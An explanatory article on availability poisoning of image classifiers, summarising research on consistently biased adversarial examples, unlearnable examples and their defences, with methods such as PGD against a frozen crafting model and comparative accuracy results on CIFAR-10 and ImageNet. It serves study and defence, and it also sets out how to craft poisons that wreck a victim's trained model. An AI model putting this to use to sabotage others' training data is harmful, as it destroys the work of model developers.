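# Poisoning training data with consistently biased adversarial examples

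## Background: poisoned training data and adversarial examples

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning system's training data to make the trained system fail. In one form, which targets image classifiers, the poisoner leaves every label correct and changes each training picture too little for people to notice, but in a way that makes a neural network misclassify it. If all the cat pictures are altered to be mistaken for deer, all the deer pictures for dogs, and so on for the other classes, a network trained on them can do no better than chance on unaltered pictures, and in some experiments it does worse.

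The technique combines research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a trained network, with research on poisoning, which is tampering with training data. The two fields had been mostly separate, and *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) connected them by training networks on adversarial examples that kept their correct labels.

### Classifiers, loss and accuracy

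A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a grid of numbers, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. In a neural network the assignment depends on a large number of adjustable values, the parameters, usually written $\theta$. To set them, a developer needs labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. Standard training minimises the average loss on the training data as given:

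$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is the loss. The training program uses the gradient to find the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

A model with low loss on its training images may still perform poorly on other images, so developers hold back some labelled images and measure test accuracy on those. Accuracy on unaltered test images is called clean accuracy. A model trained on poisoned data can have training accuracy close to 100% but clean accuracy near the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing.

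Most of the experiments use three public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class, according to the University of Central Florida. The standard version of ImageNet has over a million larger images in 1,000 classes, though many studies use only part of it. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on the full ImageNet.

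### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that adding a perturbation people hardly perceive could make a network misclassify an image. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also cause a different network, trained on a different subset of the data, to misclassify the image. A poisoner relies on this transfer because they never see the network that will learn from the altered images.

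An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people do not notice, yet a neural network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". The choice of perturbation matters because random noise of the same size does little to reduce a network's accuracy.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so it raises the loss on the correct label $y$:

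$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong answer $t$, so it lowers the loss on that label:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), t)$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). A colour image has three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

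Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, treat changes of up to 8/255 per pixel as imperceptible, and many poisoning studies use the same limit. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, go up to 32/255, which they call relatively large. Other experiments limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, so their budgets are not directly comparable with 8/255.

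The standard way to find these perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. A targeted attack runs like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Holding the network's parameters fixed, compute how the loss on the target label would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
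3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to its edge, then return to step 2.

An untargeted attack differs only in step 3, where it increases the loss on the correct label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8. Seven steps in one direction would add up to 14, but the clipping (the "projection" in the name) limits the total to 8. Speed matters less to a poisoner, and Fowl and colleagues ran 250 steps per image.

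### Availability poisoning and its rules

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning attacks by the damage they do. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy so much that the model becomes useless. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on only a few chosen inputs, such as one person's photograph. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model misbehaves only on inputs that contain the trigger, so the attacker has to control some test inputs as well as training data.

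*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that targeted attacks are hard to detect because they barely affect overall performance. Availability poisoning is easier to detect, and NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. However, the developer needs clean images to measure performance on, and can detect the poisoning this way only after paying for the training run.

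Consistently biased adversarial examples are a kind of availability poisoning in which the attacker is tightly constrained. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, describe the constraints as a game. The attacker starts with a clean, correctly labelled training set and perturbs the images within a budget, but may not change the labels. The defender trains on the result, and the attacker's score is the defender's error on clean data. Fowl and colleagues add that the attacker does not know the defender's network design, starting parameters or training routine, and that the defender trains a new network from scratch rather than adapting an existing one.

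In most of these studies the poisoner also alters the whole training set, which is a generous assumption. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses an older setting in which the attacker adds at most 3% new points, because real attackers might control only a small fraction of the data. A collapse in accuracy on a wholly poisoned set therefore does not show what a handful of poisoned images would do.

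Written out, the poisoner's problem has one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x), y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

The inner part of the poisoner's optimization problem is the victim's training on the perturbed images $x_i+\delta_i$. The outer part is to maximize the resulting network's loss on clean data. Solving this exactly for a neural network would require backpropagating through an entire training run for each update to the perturbations.

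Fowl and colleagues avoid solving the inner problem. They train an ordinary network on clean data, freeze it, and run PGD against it on every training image. This frozen network is the crafting model, and the network that later learns from the altered images is the victim model. Using a crafting model is much faster. Tao and colleagues timed an earlier attack that tackled the nested problem on CIFAR-10 at about 7,400 minutes, or more than five days, and their own attack with a crafting model at under 39 minutes.

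### Consistent bias

A targeted attack on every training image needs a rule for choosing the targets. Consistent bias, a term from Wang and colleagues, is a fixed rule that pushes all training inputs of one class toward the same wrong class, with a different wrong class for each true class. The simplest version sends class $k$ to class $k+1$ and the last class back to the first. In CIFAR-10's usual order, airplanes are pushed toward "automobile", cats toward "deer", and trucks, the last class, toward "airplane". For each of the 5,000 training pictures of cats, PGD computes a separate perturbation that makes the crafting model classify the picture as "deer". The picture still looks like a cat and keeps the label "cat".

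Random targets push one cat picture toward "ship" and the next toward "frog", so the changes to the cat pictures have no common direction. Wang and colleagues also tried targeting the wrong class that the crafting model rated least likely for each image, or the one it rated most likely. Those targets can vary within a class too. Of the five rules they compared, only the $k+1$ rule and one that swaps neighbouring classes in pairs were consistent, and only those two did much damage in their tests.

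Other groups use nearly the same rule under other names. Fowl and colleagues call their version class-targeted. They choose targets using a permutation of the labels with no fixed points, so each class is the target of exactly one other class. Tao and colleagues require only that the true class determine the target. In all these versions, images of the same class share a target, but their noise can differ. Adding the same pattern to every image in a class is a separate technique, which Huang and colleagues call class-wise noise.

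Keeping the original labels also matters. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues also perturbed images toward random or fixed targets, but then relabelled each image as its target. Networks trained on the relabelled images generalised to ordinary images.

### Adversarial training and loss-based screening

A network can learn to resist adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the training program re-perturbs the inputs at every step to raise the current model's loss, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

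$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is an untargeted attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is training. Their CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, the share of test images it still classified correctly after a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after standard training, and training took extra computation because every image had to be attacked repeatedly.

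Adversarial training uses correctly labeled adversarial examples and produces useful networks, yet poisons made with the same algorithm ruin a network. Timing explains much of the difference. The examples in adversarial training are harmless because they change with the network. If the network starts to rely on a faint pattern, the next attack can perturb that pattern, and in Mądry and colleagues' procedure each attack also starts from a new random point. A poisoner perturbs each image once, against a frozen crafting model, before the victim's training begins, so the victim trains on the same altered image in every pass. As Fowl and colleagues describe the contrast, adversarial training requires correct answers everywhere in a small ball around each image, whereas a victim of poisoning only has to fit the fixed images it receives.

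A victim can run adversarial training on poisoned images as a defence. How well this works depends heavily on how the defender's perturbation budget compares with the poisoner's.

Developers can also try to remove the poison before training. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) explains that such filtering assumes poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect. Loss-based screening uses each example's loss to detect that difference, usually treating a high loss as suspicious. In the version that Koh and colleagues describe, the defender trains a model on all the data, discards the highest-loss share of each class (5%, say), and retrains on the remainder. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) makes this iterative, repeatedly selecting the lowest-loss fraction of the data and updating the model on it.

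Koh and colleagues warned that poisoned points need not have high loss, since an attacker can pick points that the poisoned model fits easily. Tao and colleagues pointed out that if the poisoner has altered every image, a filter that removes all poisoned images would leave no training data.

### Sabotage and protection

Researchers study this technique for both attack and defence. Tao and colleagues are concerned with sabotage, because a rival could tamper with the training data that companies scrape from strangers. As evidence that the threat is real, they mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competing products, which it denied, and a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Neither confirms that such sabotage has happened.

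Huang and colleagues take the perspective of someone whose photographs are scraped. They introduced the term unlearnable examples for correctly labelled data with small perturbations that stop a model trained on it from generalising. Their example is a selfie that still looks fine as a profile picture but is useless for training a face recogniser. Their method, error-minimising noise, lowers the loss on the correct label until the example seems already learned, whereas an untargeted attack raises that loss. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company altering all its users' pictures before displaying them, which would protect privacy and also keep the data from competitors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, find that unlearnable data differs from availability poisoning mainly in intent, and they warn that protective tools could serve anti-competitive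 ends.

Which side a paper calls the defender depends on why the noise is added. Huang and colleagues use "defender" for the party that adds the noise, while Tao and colleagues use it for the party that tries to train in spite of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, go further and call the owner of the images the protector and the operator of the unwanted training pipeline the adversary.

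The poisoner's motive also affects how much an experiment proves. A protector cannot revise the noise once the picture is online, while the scraper can try any countermeasure afterwards, so Zhang and colleagues give little weight to protection tested only against scrapers who don't suspect it. The assumption that the poisoner alters every training image fits a platform that releases its own pictures far better than it fits a saboteur, who would rarely control all of a competitor's data.

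## Experiments that alter every training image

When a poisoner alters every training image, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to chance or, in several experiments, below it. On ImageNet, the strongest of these attacks reduces accuracy to about 1.5%, which is useless in practice but more than ten times chance. Both results are for a victim who trains in the standard way and takes no precautions.

### Replacing the nested problem

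Early attacks solved the training step inside the poisoner's nested problem exactly, which is possible for simple models such as support vector machines but not for deep networks.

Fowl and colleagues describe several earlier attempts to get around this. One replaced the full training run with a few of its steps, but had little effect on deep networks. TensorClog is designed to shrink the victim's gradients so that training stalls. A gradient-alignment method searches for perturbed images whose training gradients move the victim in a harmful direction. DeepConfuse trains a second network to produce the perturbations, which takes days.

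Their own method replaces the nested problem with an attack on a fixed crafting model, whose parameters are $\theta^*$. The untargeted version raises the loss on each image's true label, and the class-targeted version solves

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i \ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i), g(y_i))$$

Here $g$ is the fixed permutation that gives each class its wrong target. In the experiments, $g$ moved every label three places along the class list, so on CIFAR-10 the perturbations pushed images of cats toward "frog" and images of frogs toward "truck".

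Since $\theta^*$ does not depend on the perturbations, the sum splits into a separate problem for each image. A social media company with a suitable crafting model could therefore alter images as they arrive, without holding the whole dataset at once.

The original problem is to alter training images so that a network trained on them fails on clean images. The substitute is to find altered images that a network already trained on clean images fails on. Solving the substitute is not guaranteed to solve the original problem, so experiments have to test whether it does.

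### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues trained the crafting model for 40 epochs (full passes through the data). During the attack, they applied random image transformations, as developers commonly do in training. The whole process took about six hours on four graphics processors. They then trained victim models from scratch for 100 epochs, using five common convolutional networks. The crafting model was always a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that is the usual benchmark in this literature. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

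| Training images | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97 | 40.14 | 41.06 | 42.91 | 33.99 |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.49 | 23.79 | 23.05 | 20.90 | 20.53 |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 6.22 | 7.15 |

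Random noise within the same 8/255 budget left ResNet-18 at 90.52% test accuracy, so the size of the change cannot explain the collapse. Training did not stall either, since the poisoned ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its altered training images correctly. Random guessing would score 10%, so a network that scores 6% must be making systematic errors. This means it has learned something about the classes but attached it to the wrong labels.

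The older methods did less damage in the same comparison. TensorClog left 84.24%, gradient alignment 53.67%, DeepConfuse 31.10% and error-minimising noise 19.85%.

Fowl and colleagues found that the class-targeted attack was more stable than the untargeted one, whose damage varied widely with the random starting point. They report one of their better untargeted sets, so the two attacks' similar results at 8/255 overstate how well the untargeted attack typically works. At 4/255, the class-targeted attack was clearly stronger, reducing ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.79%, compared with 40.14% for the untargeted attack.

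Weaker attacks on the crafting model produce weaker poisons. With 100 steps instead of 250, the untargeted poison reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.87%, and with 50 steps to 16.53%. A single-step attack left accuracy at 76.35%. Poisons from an adversarially trained crafting model were nearly harmless, leaving accuracy at 81.79%.

### A thousand classes

On the full ImageNet, class-targeted poisons did far more damage than untargeted ones. ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on clean images. With poisons at 8/255, accuracy fell to 36.63% for the untargeted attack and 1.45% for the class-targeted attack. Even at 4/255, the class-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 3.57%.

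Fowl and colleagues suspect that the number of classes is responsible. An untargeted attack pushes each picture toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and they found that these classes can be relatively few. Suppose the attack adds an ostrich pattern to pictures from fifty classes. The pattern then appears under fifty labels, so a network that detects it learns almost nothing about which of the fifty is right. Training therefore does little to make the network use the pattern, and the network relies on the real content of the pictures instead. Under a permutation, the ostrich pattern appears in pictures from only one class, so it predicts the label very well.

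One hypothesis is that, because CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, an untargeted attack can spread its targets usefully by luck. This would explain both the attack's good CIFAR-10 score and its instability. Wang, Wang and Wang's comparison of five targeting rules fits this hypothesis, since only the consistent rules did much damage. They designed their own consistently biased attack, ADVIN, to defeat adversarial training, and it reduces accuracy to 13.12% under standard training.

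### Wrong-class bias and other class signals

Tao and colleagues built five attacks, P1 to P5, to test a defence. Comparing the attacks also helps test what makes a poison effective, because they differ in whether the images of a class share one perturbation and in the direction of the perturbation. The table shows the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Training on clean images gave 94.62%.

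| Attack | Perturbation | Direction | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Separate for each image | Toward a wrong class fixed by the true class | 15.70% |
| P2 | Separate for each image | Toward the correct class | 61.35% |
| P3 | One per class | Toward a wrong class fixed by the true class | 9.40% |
| P4 | One per class | Toward the correct class | 13.58% |
| P5 | One per class | None (random noise) | 10.12% |

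Only P1 and P3 are consistently biased toward a wrong class. P1 is essentially the class-targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues. P3 adds a single perturbation to every image of a class, chosen to make the crafting model classify any of them as the wrong class. P2 and P4, which Tao and colleagues call hypocritical, increase the crafting model's confidence in the correct class. P5 needs no crafting model and takes about six seconds to generate for all of CIFAR-10.

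P1 and P2 both attack a clean-trained model to give every image its own perturbation, and they differ only in direction. Pushing images toward a wrong class instead of the right one lowers the victim's accuracy by another 46 points. When all images in a class share the same perturbation, direction hardly matters, and random noise works as well as any other perturbation.

P5 is evidence that the wrong-class bias does not cause every collapse in accuracy. Its patterns mean nothing to a network before it trains on them. They work because every cat picture carries the same pattern, so the network can identify the label without recognising a cat. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier results in which random noise drawn afresh for each image leaves ResNet-18 at about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while noise drawn once per class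 leaves it at about 10%.

Shared noise has its own weaknesses. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that averaging the images of a class recovers the pattern, which makes it easy to remove. P1 has no single pattern that averaging could recover. Huang and colleagues found that class-wise random noise takes time to do damage, so a victim who stops training at about the 15th epoch can avoid most of it. Stopping early helped less against class-wise adversarial noise, where accuracy never rose above 50%.

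Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also built a poison that falls between the two designs. Each image gets different noise, but all the noise for a class follows the same rule, in which every value is a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours. ResNet-18 trained with this autoregressive noise reached only 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.24% on CIFAR-100. Making the noise requires neither a crafting model nor a wrong class to target. These effective poisons all add a regularity, such as a consistent bias, that predicts the label and is easier to learn than the picture.

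The attack does not always succeed. Tao and colleagues also tested their poisons on a tiny two-class ImageNet task, bulbuls against jellyfish, with a budget of 0.1, roughly three times the usual one. P1 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy only to 84%, compared with 96% on clean data and 50% by chance. P2, the weakest attack on CIFAR-10, reduced it to 57%. The test set had only 100 images, so small differences mean little, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between P1 and P2. The reason for the reversal is unclear, and few other groups have tested these poisons on so few classes.

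### Error-minimising noise and its successors

Huang and colleagues compute their error-minimising noise together with the network instead of against a finished one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

This is the adversarial training formula with the inner maximum changed to a minimum. The procedure alternates between training the network for a limited number of steps on the current perturbed images and using PGD to adjust the noise to reduce the remaining loss. It stops once the network's error rate on the perturbed images falls below a set threshold.

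ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 19.93% on CIFAR-10 and 14.81% on CIFAR-100 when each image had its own noise, and to 16.42% and 3.95% when all images in a class shared one pattern.

P2 also lowers the loss on the correct label, yet it left accuracy at 61.35%, probably because of the model used to craft the noise. A network that has finished training on clean images already classifies most of them correctly with high confidence, so the attack has little loss left to reduce and little to guide it. Huang and colleagues start adding noise while the network is still learning, so the network can learn to identify the class partly from the noise. They also limit how much the network trains between noise updates, which they consider necessary for finding effective noise.

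*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps this alternating scheme but changes the objective used to optimise the noise. Its method, MI-UE, makes the features that a network computes for images of the same class point in nearly the same direction, and keeps those of different classes apart. MI stands for mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence that the paper uses to explain the effect.

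In tests with perturbations of up to 8/255, MI-UE reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all within 0.2 percentage points of chance. Adversarial poisons reduced it to 11.21% on CIFAR-10 and 3.73% on CIFAR-100.

The more useful gain is that MI-UE works with smaller perturbations. At 4/255, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.49%, whereas the class-targeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues reduced it to 23.79%. At 8/255, further reductions under standard training matter little, because a network that is right 10% of the time is no more use to its owner than one that is right 6% of the time.

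### Why scores differ between papers

The same attack can perform well in one paper and only moderately in another. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that poisoning and backdoor attacks are "highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup". Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, built a shared benchmark for availability poisoning because differing setups made new methods hard to compare. The table shows their results and those of three other groups as clean accuracy in per cent, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

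| Attack | Fowl and colleagues | Tao and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisons | 6.25 to 7.25 | 15.70 | 6.27 | 11.21 |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85 | – | 20.78 | 24.17 |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10 | 15.76 | 15.19 | – |
| Hypocritical noise (P2) | – | 61.35 | 70.38 | – |

Part of the spread comes from how the poisons were crafted. When Fowl and colleagues crafted their poisons on a VGG19 network instead of a ResNet-18, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 victim rose from 6.25% to 18.53%. Tao and colleagues crafted poisons on a VGG network in their baseline experiments, and P1 used 100 attack steps instead of 250. Either choice would weaken the poison.

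The victim's training recipe also varies. Fowl and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) three times. Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, starting with a high learning rate and lowering it smoothly.

Papers disagree more sharply about whether adversarial poisons work at all. Huang and colleagues reported that error-maximising noise, computed separately for each image, did not stop ResNet-18 from learning. They used an untargeted attack with 20 steps. Fowl and colleagues got 76.35% accuracy with one step and 16.53% with 50, and untargeted poisons vary in quality, so the two papers need not conflict. Huang and colleagues probably tested a weak poison of this type and drew too broad a conclusion.

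Larger gaps appear when the limit is on the perturbation's overall length (its $\ell_2$ norm). Changing each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation of length $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues allow a length of 1, equivalent to changing every number by 4.6 levels. Tao and colleagues allow 0.5 in their baseline tests, or about 2.3 levels. With the limit at 0.5, a VGG-16 network reached 38.7% accuracy under P1 and 72.9% under P2.

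Under the budget of length 1, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured accuracy of 16.84% for untargeted adversarial poisons on CIFAR-10 and 26.94% for error-minimising noise. (One table in the paper swaps these two figures, but the other tables and the text agree on this order.) On CIFAR-100, the error-minimising noise had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 74.58%, compared with 75.30% for clean data. The same kind of noise at 8/255 left accuracy at 14.81% in Huang and colleagues' tests, 3.03% in Qin and colleagues' and 2.09% in Zhu and colleagues'. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to adapt the procedure to get it to converge under their budget, so their result may reflect the adaptation more than the method itself.

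Differences of a few points between papers are therefore almost useless for judging which attack is better. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, though researchers usually have more practice tuning their own method than its rivals.

### Transfer to other networks

A poison has to work on network designs other than the one it was crafted on, and it does among ordinary convolutional networks. Poisons that Fowl and colleagues crafted on ResNet-18 reduced all five victim networks to between 6% and 11% accuracy. Poisons crafted on other networks were weaker but still damaging. VGG19 was the least effective of the five crafting models, and its poisons left victims with between 17.59% and 23.77% accuracy.

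Error-minimising noise also transfers between networks. In Qin and colleagues' tests, noise made with ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of four other networks to between 13.60% and 15.62%, lower than the 20.78% it left on ResNet-18 itself. An exception is P5, which Tao and colleagues found ineffective against DenseNet-121, although it was highly effective against other networks. They suggest that DenseNet-121 is less prone to learn simple random patterns, but they did not investigate further.

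Vision transformers resist adversarial poisons better than convolutional networks do. They divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, instead of sliding small filters across the image. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the poisons reduced a transformer's accuracy to 24.21%, compared with 90.92% after clean training. Under the $\ell_2$ budget used by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a transformer trained on the poisons reached 41.70%. Both losses are severe, but accuracy stayed above chance.

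Adversarial poisons can have almost no effect on very shallow networks. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on them, and it reached 55.78% accuracy, compared with 56.15% when trained on clean images. With three layers, the figures were 61.03% and 62.12%. The accuracy of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, fell from 80.68% to 31.38%. MI-UE was much more effective, reducing accuracy to between 10.80% and 17.82% for these three networks and to 15.51% for a vision transformer.

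The immunity of shallow networks is a minor problem for someone protecting photographs, because these networks perform poorly even on clean data. But it shows that the altered pictures still contain usable information about their true classes. The deeper networks received the same information but learned to rely on something else.

### The limits of full control

The poisoner has nearly every advantage in these experiments. It alters all the images, usually has a good crafting model, and faces a victim who trains on the labels as supplied. The results show the most harm these particular attacks do when the poisoner has that much control, which is a complete loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. They don't show how much harm remains when the poisoner lacks one of these advantages.

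The victim has the advantage of choosing the training method. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. SimCLR first trains a network, without labels, to give similar features to two randomly altered versions of the same picture. A simple linear classifier then learns the labels from those features. Clean images gave 91.3% accuracy. Class-targeted adversarial poisons reduced this to 48.4% and untargeted ones to 41.5%, so a victim who switched to SimCLR would get a poor but working model. Error-minimising noise gave almost no protection, with accuracy at 89.0%.

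A poisoner who anticipates the switch can close part of this gap. Wang, Zhu and Gao crafted class-targeted poisons using the strong image transformations that contrastive learning uses, such as colour changes and conversion to greyscale, and SimCLR's accuracy fell to 39.1%, which is still about four times chance.

A platform also has an advantage in training the crafting model, which requires clean, labelled images of the same classes. The platform has these for its own users' pictures, but an outside saboteur may not. Fowl and colleagues call this data requirement a main limitation of their method, though they think poisons crafted on one dataset might transfer to another.

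The attacker's largest advantage in these experiments is control of the whole dataset. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports that availability attacks usually need to alter 100% of the training images to stay effective. The experiments don't cover a scraper who also has clean pictures of the same classes.

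## Experiments on what the poisoned network has learned

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a network can fit poisoned pictures almost perfectly and still fail on clean ones. Fowl and colleagues think the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class, which the network learns under the wrong label. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, argue that the perturbations are so easy to recognize that the network can ignore the picture. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of information, with the network's features for poisoned pictures depending less on its features for clean ones. These explanations overlap, and the experiments behind them often use different poisons.

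### Features of the wrong class

The idea of wrong-class features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

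A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. For example, a faint texture might predict "cat" as well as pointed ears do, but changing each pixel by a few levels can erase the texture from a cat or add it to a dog. Standard training rewards only prediction, so a network uses both robust and non-robust features.

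To test whether non-robust features are real, Ilyas and colleagues pushed each training image toward a target class and then relabelled it as that target. A dog picture pushed toward "cat", for example, received the label "cat". They chose the targets at random in one dataset. In the other, the true class determined the target, as it does under consistent bias. Every label in this second dataset looks wrong to a person, but a network trained on it correctly classified 43.7% of clean test images on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a restricted version of ImageNet. Networks trained with random targets reached 63.3% and 87.9%.

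The dataset with deterministic targets gives stronger evidence, even though its score is lower. When targets are random, the perturbation may add a little robust content from the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found a small amount of this leakage. When targets are deterministic, the visible content is misleading. If every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, a network that relied on what people can see would label clean dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. A score of 43.7% means that the network learned much of how to recognise cats from faint changes to pictures of dogs.

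A class-targeted poison uses the same kind of image and keeps the original label. Fowl and colleagues explain the damage with the same pair of classes:

1. The attack adds faint cat features to every dog picture, and the label stays "dog".
2. The victim finds these features in all its dog pictures and learns that they mean "dog".
3. At test time the victim receives a clean picture of a cat, which has the same faint features naturally.
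4. The victim answers "dog".

The cat's visible features still point to "cat", because the training pictures labelled "cat" did show cats. The victim's prediction therefore depends on whether it gives more weight to the visible features or the faint ones. Clean accuracy is 6% or 7%, so the faint features must nearly always outweigh the visible ones.

To check this account, Fowl and colleagues first tested the victim on the original, unperturbed versions of its training pictures. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned versions correctly but only 6.16% of the originals, about the same as its accuracy on the test set. Ordinary overfitting would not produce this gap, since a network that had memorised the pictures should still recognise them after a change of at most 8 levels per pixel. Removing the perturbation turned correct answers into wrong ones, so the clean pictures acted as adversarial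 examples for the victim.

Next they compared the victim's mistakes with the crafting model's. The victim confused the same pairs of classes, but in the opposite direction. For example, if the attack made the crafting model mistake dogs for cats, the victim would mistake clean cats for dogs. The experiments used a three-place shift, so clean frogs should be classified as "cat" if this account is right. These reversed errors are the most specific evidence for wrong-class features, because a network that had merely failed to learn would not be expected to make them. Accuracy below chance is less dependable evidence, because other groups measured accuracy above chance for nearly the same poison.

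Finally, Fowl and colleagues repeated the relabelling, giving each poison the class that the crafting model predicted for it. Their baseline of 6.25% is the score of the untargeted poisons, so this test does not exactly match either of the earlier datasets. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Training images | Labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Clean | True class | 95.3% |
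| Ilyas and colleagues | Pushed toward random targets | Target | 63.3% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Pushed toward a target fixed by the true class | Target | 43.7% |
| Fowl and colleagues | Untargeted poisons | True class | 6.25% |
| Fowl and colleagues | Untargeted poisons | Crafting model's answer | 78.98% |
| Fowl and colleagues | Photographs of house numbers | Crafting model's answer | 30.19% |

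Using the crafting model's full list of class probabilities as the label, instead of its top answer, gave 75.69%. A victim cannot use this as a defence without the crafting model, and training a similar model requires clean data, which the victim lacks.

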